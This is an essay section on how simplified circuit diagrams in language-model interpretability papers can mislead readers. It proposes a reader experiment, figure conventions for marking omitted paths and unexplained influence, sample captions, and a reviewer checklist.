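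Corrections can also take years to reach readers. Discover magazine covered Tal and Wansink's chart study in 2014, in *People Are More Swayed by Things That Look Sciencey*. Its follow-up, *Three Years Later, Coauthor of "Blinded with Science" Paper Has Made Some* (2018), reported that Wansink had retracted some of his work. Others had failed to replicate the chart study, but the magazine added this only after readers pointed it out.

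### An experiment on circuit figures

An experiment could settle much of this by comparing readers' specific beliefs about a model with how the model actually works. It would need models whose mechanisms researchers know. Small networks built by hand would work, and so would some of the weight-sparse models that Gao and colleagues trained, because researchers can switch off each route and measure the result.

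The study might use twelve mechanisms. For six, a tidy diagram would show everything that matters to the answer, and for the other six it would leave out a second route that matters. Without the complete cases, researchers couldn't tell whether a fuller diagram makes people more accurate or just more suspicious of every diagram. Some mechanisms should match how a person would solve the task and others should be surprising, so that researchers don't mistake the effect of plausibility for an effect of the drawing.

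Every participant would read the same short text, which mentions any second route once. Researchers would then randomly assign each person to one of four versions:

- the text alone
- the text and a tidy schematic
- the text and a fuller schematic that includes the second route
- the text and a generic diagram of a neural network, which looks technical but says nothing about this mechanism

Because the text is the same each time, any difference in belief must come from the figure. The generic diagram tests whether looking technical is enough to persuade readers. The replications by Michael and colleagues and by Dragicevic and Jansen make that unlikely. A second run could remove the sentence about the other route, to imitate a figure shared without its paper.

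Participants should answer by making predictions. Suppose a model gives an answer with 90% probability, and switching off the route shown in the tidy diagram reduces this to 60%, a drop of 30 points. If participants who see only the text predict a drop of 40 points and those who see the diagram predict 75, the diagram has added 35 points of error to their judgment of how complete the drawn route is. Participants would also say whether the model could reach the answer another way, and on how many of 100 similar prompts the same route would decide the answer. These questions cover all three kinds of overstated tidiness.

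Participants should also rate their understanding of the mechanism before and after writing out how it works. If the tidy schematic raises the first rating but the second is much lower, the figure has produced the illusion that Rozenblit and Keil described. A short memory test would show whether the tidy version also has the advantages that Mayer's work predicts.

The sample would have to be large, because effects in this area tend to be small and to shrink when others repeat the work. For a difference of $d$ standard deviations between two versions, the number of people needed per version is roughly

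$$n \approx \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{d^2}$$

This gives an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% threshold. For $d = 0.2$, it requires about 390 people per version, or nearly 1,600 in total. There aren't enough interpretability researchers for that, so each specialist would see all twelve mechanisms, with the version of the figure varying between mechanisms. Using many mechanisms is also important for general readers, because Väth and colleagues found that ratings varied about as much between topics as between good and bad explanations.

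If the tidy schematic increased readers' errors only where it left out a route that matters, authors would know that those omissions mislead readers and that the others are harmless. If it improved predictions about the drawn route without causing errors about the rest, the case for tidy figures would be strong. If readers made the same mistakes with the text alone, the problem would be the text's explanation, and redrawing the figure wouldn't fix it.

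## How a figure can show what it leaves out

Authors of circuit schematics already warn readers that the drawing is incomplete, but most of their warnings disappear when somebody copies the figure.

Ameisen and colleagues published their paper as a web page, where readers can hover over a box to see the features inside it. In the diagram of 36 + 59, readers learn by hovering that features in the same box work at different levels of precision. Lindsey and colleagues call their diagrams simplified and link to the interactive graphs. For a French prompt that asks for the opposite of "small", they show a simple diagram and a more detailed one, and link to a rawer version in the caption. The detailed diagram includes a "predict size" group that the simple one omits because its effect is weaker. Both teams also print intervention results on the boxes, as the percentage of a group's original activity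 that remained.

| Warning | PDF of the paper | Slide | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hover text | Lost | Lost | Lost |
| Link to the full graph | Usually survives | Survives if someone copies it | Lost |
| "Simplified" in the text or caption | Survives | Usually lost | Usually lost |
| Percentages on boxes | Survive | Survive | Survive, but without their explanation |

The percentages stay with the figure longest because they are part of the image. But they are results from an experiment, and a reader who sees only "30%" on a box could easily mistake it for that box's share of the answer.

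Authors can't control where a figure ends up, so any omission that would change the reader's conclusion needs a mark in the image itself. Numbers that qualify the claim can go in the caption, and the rest can be linked.

### Why authors leave the marks out

In *Why Authors Don't Visualize Uncertainty*, Hullman (2019) looked at 612 charts from news, survey and economic organisations. Of the 449 that presented data for readers to draw inferences from, only 14 (3%) showed any uncertainty.

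Hullman also surveyed 90 people who regularly make charts for others. Nearly half had intended or tried to show uncertainty in a chart during the past year and then left it out. Their most common reasons were that they didn't want to confuse viewers (62%), didn't have the information (47%) or didn't know how to calculate it (26%). Another 17% didn't want the data to look questionable. Hullman recruited the respondents on Twitter, so the percentages may not apply to chart makers in general.

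Lack of information is a weaker excuse for not showing what a circuit schematic leaves out, because standard tools can score the graph. The risk of confusing readers is a more serious concern, since every mark described below adds clutter to the figure.

In interviews, chart makers often said that they had already checked the data, so readers didn't need to see the uncertainty. An author who has run successful interventions may feel the same way. But the reader hasn't seen the other paths in the graph that the author judged unimportant.

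*Mixed Uncertainty in One View* (Fygenson, Padilla and Matzen, 2026) cites research showing that when a figure leaves out uncertainty, readers make their own guesses about it, which vary widely. It also cites evidence that people trust summary charts more than charts with several competing forecasts. Readers might therefore trust a fuller schematic less, which would be good if they trusted the simpler version too much.

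### Which conventions exist

"Suggested here" in this table means that the convention doesn't come from a published source.

| Convention | Form of overstated tidiness it addresses | Status |
|---|---|---|
| "Unexplained" box | Completeness | Error nodes are in use in full graphs; the box in a schematic is suggested here |
| Stub for an omitted path | Completeness and unity | Notes in the text are in use; stubs are suggested here |
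| Small image of the pruned graph | Completeness | Links are in use; the image is suggested here |
| Feature counts on boxes | Unity | Counts in the text are in use; counts on boxes are suggested here |
| Arrow width by weight | Unity | A formula for the weight is in use; three fixed widths are suggested here |
| Different lines for tested and untested arrows | Completeness | Proposed in visualization research for less trusted links; this version is suggested here |
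| Scores in the caption | Completeness | In use for graphs; scores for the drawing itself are suggested here |
| Prompts tried and failed | Generality | In use for an automated method; suggested here for single schematics |

### Decide what the figure claims

Before drawing a figure, the author should write down the question it answers and how broadly the answer is meant to apply. A figure that explains why the model chose "basketball" over "football" on one prompt requires different boxes from a figure that explains how the model recalls facts about athletes.

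A short version of that sentence makes a good title inside the image, such as "One route to 'Austin', from one prompt". It takes up almost no space and stays with the figure in a screenshot. Readers can see from it that the figure shows only one of the routes and may not apply to other prompts, but they need numbers to judge how important the other routes are.

### Add up what the drawing covers

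Two replacement scores are enough to divide the influence on an output into three parts. Let $R_{\text{graph}}$ be the score of the full graph before pruning. Let $R_{\text{drawing}}$ be the score when everything missing from the drawing counts as error. Then:

$$\underbrace{R_{\text{drawing}}}_{\text{drawn}} + \underbrace{(R_{\text{graph}} - R_{\text{drawing}})}_{\text{known but not drawn}} + \underbrace{(1 - R_{\text{graph}})}_{\text{unexplained}} = 1$$

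The author can print these as a thin bar with three segments under the schematic. The bar is a new suggestion. Ameisen and colleagues did not score their schematics because of "boring" features. Those features belong in the middle segment, where a label such as "mostly features that mark the prompt as maths" can explain them. Only the last segment represents activity that nobody can interpret.

Omitted arrows have to count as error too. The Dallas diagram includes boxes for "Dallas" and "Austin" but omits the direct connection between them. A score that penalised only missing features would not count that omission.

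The bar can also look more precise than it is. Because the scores count influence both for and against the answer, an unexplained segment of 40% doesn't mean that 40% of the answer's probability is unexplained. Rounding the segments to the nearest 10% is usually precise enough.

An "unexplained" box shows where the error enters, which the bar can't show. If most of the input to a "Texas" box came from error nodes, the figure would be weak evidence that "Dallas" activated it, even if the rest of the graph scored well. Giving every group its own unexplained box would double the number of boxes, so a reasonable rule is to add one only where error supplies more than a quarter of a group's input. This cutoff is arbitrary, so the caption should state it.

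Readers won't judge the size of that box accurately. *Sketchy Rendering for Information Visualization* (Wood, Isenberg and colleagues, 2012) reports an experiment in which people estimated how large one shape was compared with another. The true ratio accounted for 56% of the variation in their answers for rectangles and only 35% for circles. The box should therefore be a rectangle with its percentage printed inside.

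### Mark the paths that are missing

A stub is a short arrow into or out of a single box, labelled with what it stands for. In the Dallas figure, a stub into "Austin" labelled "direct from Dallas" would show the shortcut without a line across the whole diagram.

Stubs would also make omissions visible in a screenshot of the figure. Authors now mention some omissions only in words, such as the two routes that Ameisen and colleagues left out for the World War II question.

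Authors need a rule for which omitted paths get a stub, so that they don't pick only the ones that fit their explanation. One rule is to give a stub to every omitted path that has at least as much influence as the weakest path in the drawing. All the weaker paths can share one stub, labelled with the number of features and their total influence. If an omitted path makes the answer less likely, its stub should end in a flat bar instead of an arrowhead.

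A small image of the pruned graph beside the schematic, with the drawn features in colour, shows at a glance how much the author selected, but it takes up space and its labels are too small to read. It can exaggerate the omissions, because many of the undrawn features, shown as grey dots, may be near-copies of one feature or may only mark the topic. It can also understate them, because pruning has usually already removed about 90% of the nodes. If there isn't room for both, the bar is more useful.

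### Say what is in each box

Printing the number of features on each box is easy, and it shows readers that a box is a group and that the groups differ in size. But a count doesn't measure influence, and counts from different transcoders aren't comparable because larger transcoders split concepts into narrower features. If the features in a box do noticeably different things, the label should reflect that. "Michael Jordan and other celebrities" is a better label than "Michael Jordan" for the mixed box in that diagram.

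Counts can also show how far a diagram generalises. Lindsey and colleagues drew closely matching diagrams for the "opposite of small" prompt in English, French and Chinese. Of the 27 features in the multilingual boxes, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 appeared in all three pruned graphs. The researchers give these numbers in a side note. Printing "10 of 27 in all three graphs" under the diagrams would show readers that the matching boxes contained partly different features.

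One of Hullman's survey respondents described a related design for charts, which sorts observations into those seen at least once, sometimes and all the time. Similarly, an author with graphs for ten similar prompts could label each box with how often it appears, for example "in 9 of 10 graphs". This works only if the author uses the same grouping rule for every graph.

### Show the strength of each arrow and the evidence for it

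Width is a natural way to show an arrow's strength, which can be calculated with Ameisen and colleagues' formula for arrows between groups. Three widths are enough, because a continuous scale would suggest more precision than an average over two groups of features can have. *The Impact of Uncertainty Visualization on Trust in Thematic Maps* (2026) takes the same approach to uncertainty, using three levels instead of margins of error so that non-experts can interpret the maps. The figure also needs stubs beside the arrows so that readers can compare the drawn route with the omitted ones.

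A separate mark should show whether an intervention has tested the arrow. Visualization researchers have proposed dotted or wavy lines for less trusted relationships, but readers don't reliably understand such marks without help. In *Evaluating Sketchy Lines for the Visualization of Qualitative Uncertainty*, Boukhelifa, Bezerianos and colleagues (2012) showed 210 people diagrams, including a social network and a family tree, in which some lines looked hand-drawn. People mentioned uncertainty in only 11.7% of their interpretations, while in 36.7% they said that the line stood for a different relationship.

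People did somewhat better when they could choose from a list. Of another 168 people, 22.0% chose uncertainty as the meaning of the sketchy lines, and 22.6% of a further 168 chose it for blurred ones. For sketchy lines in abstract diagrams, which are closer to circuit schematics, the share was 28.6%. So even in the best case, most readers would need a legend.

Readers are also poor at judging how strong these effects are. When Boukhelifa and colleagues asked 160 people to rate lines on a scale from 0 to 100, the average error ranged from 12.3 points for shades of grey to 16.6 for sketchiness. In Wood and colleagues' comparisons of sketchy shapes, the typical error was about 30 points, and some people's answers were unrelated to the true values. A line style should therefore distinguish only two cases, tested and untested.

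Dashes are a reasonable choice for untested arrows. Participants in a study by Boukhelifa and colleagues preferred them to blur, grey and sketchiness, and any drawing program can produce them. But Lindsey and colleagues already use dotted lines in some diagrams for effects that work through attention, and for an indirect effect through two inhibitory steps, so the legend has to define which meaning applies.

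Transparency is an alternative. *Perception of Line Attributes for Visualization* (2023) describes a study in which a graph's connections had to show both a main attribute and uncertainty. Transparency, fuzziness and grain were all robust choices for showing the uncertainty. On a circuit diagram, though, readers could mistake a faint arrow for a weak effect.

The newest evidence favours plain words as a default. Fygenson and colleagues ran three experiments with 923 people, who played an electricity grid operator deciding whether to cut the power before strong winds. Each chart showed a wind forecast, and some also showed the forecasters' confidence in it. Written confidence levels changed people's decisions, and some versions with colour, blur or transparency worked about as well as text. The participants were members of the public reading forecasts, so the result may not carry over to researchers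 reading circuit diagrams. Still, a label such as "not tested" next to an arrow needs no legend and is hard to misread.

An arrow should count as tested only if the test could have failed, so direct effects that the method nearly guarantees don't count as evidence. The author should draw an arrow as solid only if changing its source also affected the output, or a group at least two steps away, in the way the graph predicted.

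Drawing the whole schematic in a sketchy style can't replace these marks because it doesn't show which parts are uncertain. There is also little evidence that it makes readers more critical. When Wood and colleagues asked 52 people to annotate charts, the median was 7 annotations for the sketchy versions and 6 for the ordinary ones, which was not a significant difference.

### Write the caption

Some published captions contain part of what a reader needs. One in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* gives the prompt, the answer, the pruning threshold (0.40) and the number of features left (42). Another gives the success rate on the capital-city questions and the reasons for the three failures. In *CLT-Forge*, the caption of a GPT-2 graph for the sentence 'The opposite of "large" is' includes the graph's replacement score (0.77).

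A score should be labeled with what it measures. The toy graph has a replacement score of 0.60, but its F1 path alone scores 0.30. Printing 0.60 under a drawing of only that path would make the drawing's coverage look twice as high as it is.

To show how general an account is, the caption should state how many similar prompts the author tried, how the author chose them, and on how many the account held. If a mechanism appears on 8 of only 10 randomly chosen prompts, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 44% to 97%. If the author chose prompts that seemed likely to work, the count is even weaker evidence of how common the mechanism is.

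### The toy graph with its omissions marked

The tidy drawing of the toy graph would show only the prompt, F1 and the output, joined by two arrows. This version adds the missing path and the error:

```
                                 omitted: 1 feature (F2)

| 30%

v
Prompt --60%--> [F1: 1 feature] --50%--> [Output]
                       ^                    ^
                       | 40%                | 20%
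                 [unexplained]        [unexplained]
```

A caption for it could read:

> This invented example shows one route to the output for one prompt. The route through F1 carries 30% of the influence on the output. Another 30% runs through F2, which the drawing leaves out. The other 40% starts in error nodes, so nobody can trace it further. The number on each arrow is its share of the input to the box it points to. No intervention has tested the dashed arrows, and no other prompts have been tried.

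Half of the 40% reaches the output directly, and the other half passes through F1, since F1 supplies 50% of the output's input and gets 40% of its own input from error.

The percentages on the arrows into each box add up to 100%, so readers can check whether any inputs are missing. Even in the tidy drawing, labeling the two arrows 60% and 50% would show readers that F1 and the output each had other inputs.

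The additions complicate a drawing this small, raising the number of arrows from two to five. In a schematic with ten boxes, the author could print percentages on the arrows, add stubs only for the strongest missing paths, and show the rest in the bar.

### A caption for the Dallas figure

Lindsey and colleagues' paper supplies enough information for most of a caption:

> This diagram shows one route by which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin". Each box is a group of features that the researchers chose before running interventions, and the text doesn't say how many features each box contains. The arrows come from a replacement model. Inhibiting the groups in the original model confirmed the main effects, and swapping the Texas features for California ones changed the answer to "Sacramento". The diagram omits direct connections from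 "Dallas" to "Austin" features and a late feature that makes "Austin" less likely. The strength of those connections is not given, nor are the shares of influence that are drawn, known but not drawn, and unexplained. A prompt about Oakland produced a matching diagram, but the total number of similar prompts tried is not given.

The paper reports other numbers, such as the size of the replacement model and the activity left in each group after an intervention, but they don't measure how much of this answer the drawing explains, so they can't fill the gaps in the caption.

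Readers can count the features in each box in the interactive graph. The most important number still missing is the strength of the shortcut. Such numbers aren't unusually hard to produce, since Birardi and Paulo reported a feature count and a replacement score for the hand-made Gemma drawing.

Writing "not given" looks awkward, but it is better than omitting the number without comment. Readers can see what to ask about, and the author has a reason to calculate the number before publishing.

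### A checklist for reviewers

A reviewer can check most of this in under an hour if the interactive graph is available.

1. **Claim.** Read the title and caption without the main text. If they describe a whole task and the evidence comes from one prompt, ask for narrower wording or more prompts.
2. **Coverage.** Find out whether each score belongs to the full graph, the pruned graph or the drawing. For the drawing, check that omitted arrows counted as error as well as omitted features.
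3. **Missing paths.** Look in the graph for the strongest path that the figure omits. If it is stronger than the weakest path in the figure, ask for a stub.
4. **Error.** Check the inputs to the box that the argument depends on most. If a large share comes from error nodes, the figure should show it at that box.
5. **Boxes.** Open the box with the most features and compare the two that look least alike. If they do different jobs, ask for a new label or two boxes.
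6. **Arrows.** Choose one arrow that the author describes as tested and find the experiment. It should report how strongly the researchers changed the features and up to which layer, and the result should be one that the method didn't guarantee.
7. **Other prompts.** Look for the number of prompts tried, how the author chose them and what happened on the failures. If the author tried only one, the caption should say so.
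8. **Screenshot.** Crop the figure so that the caption disappears. If a second route or a large unexplained share would change the answer to the figure's question, some sign of it should still be visible.
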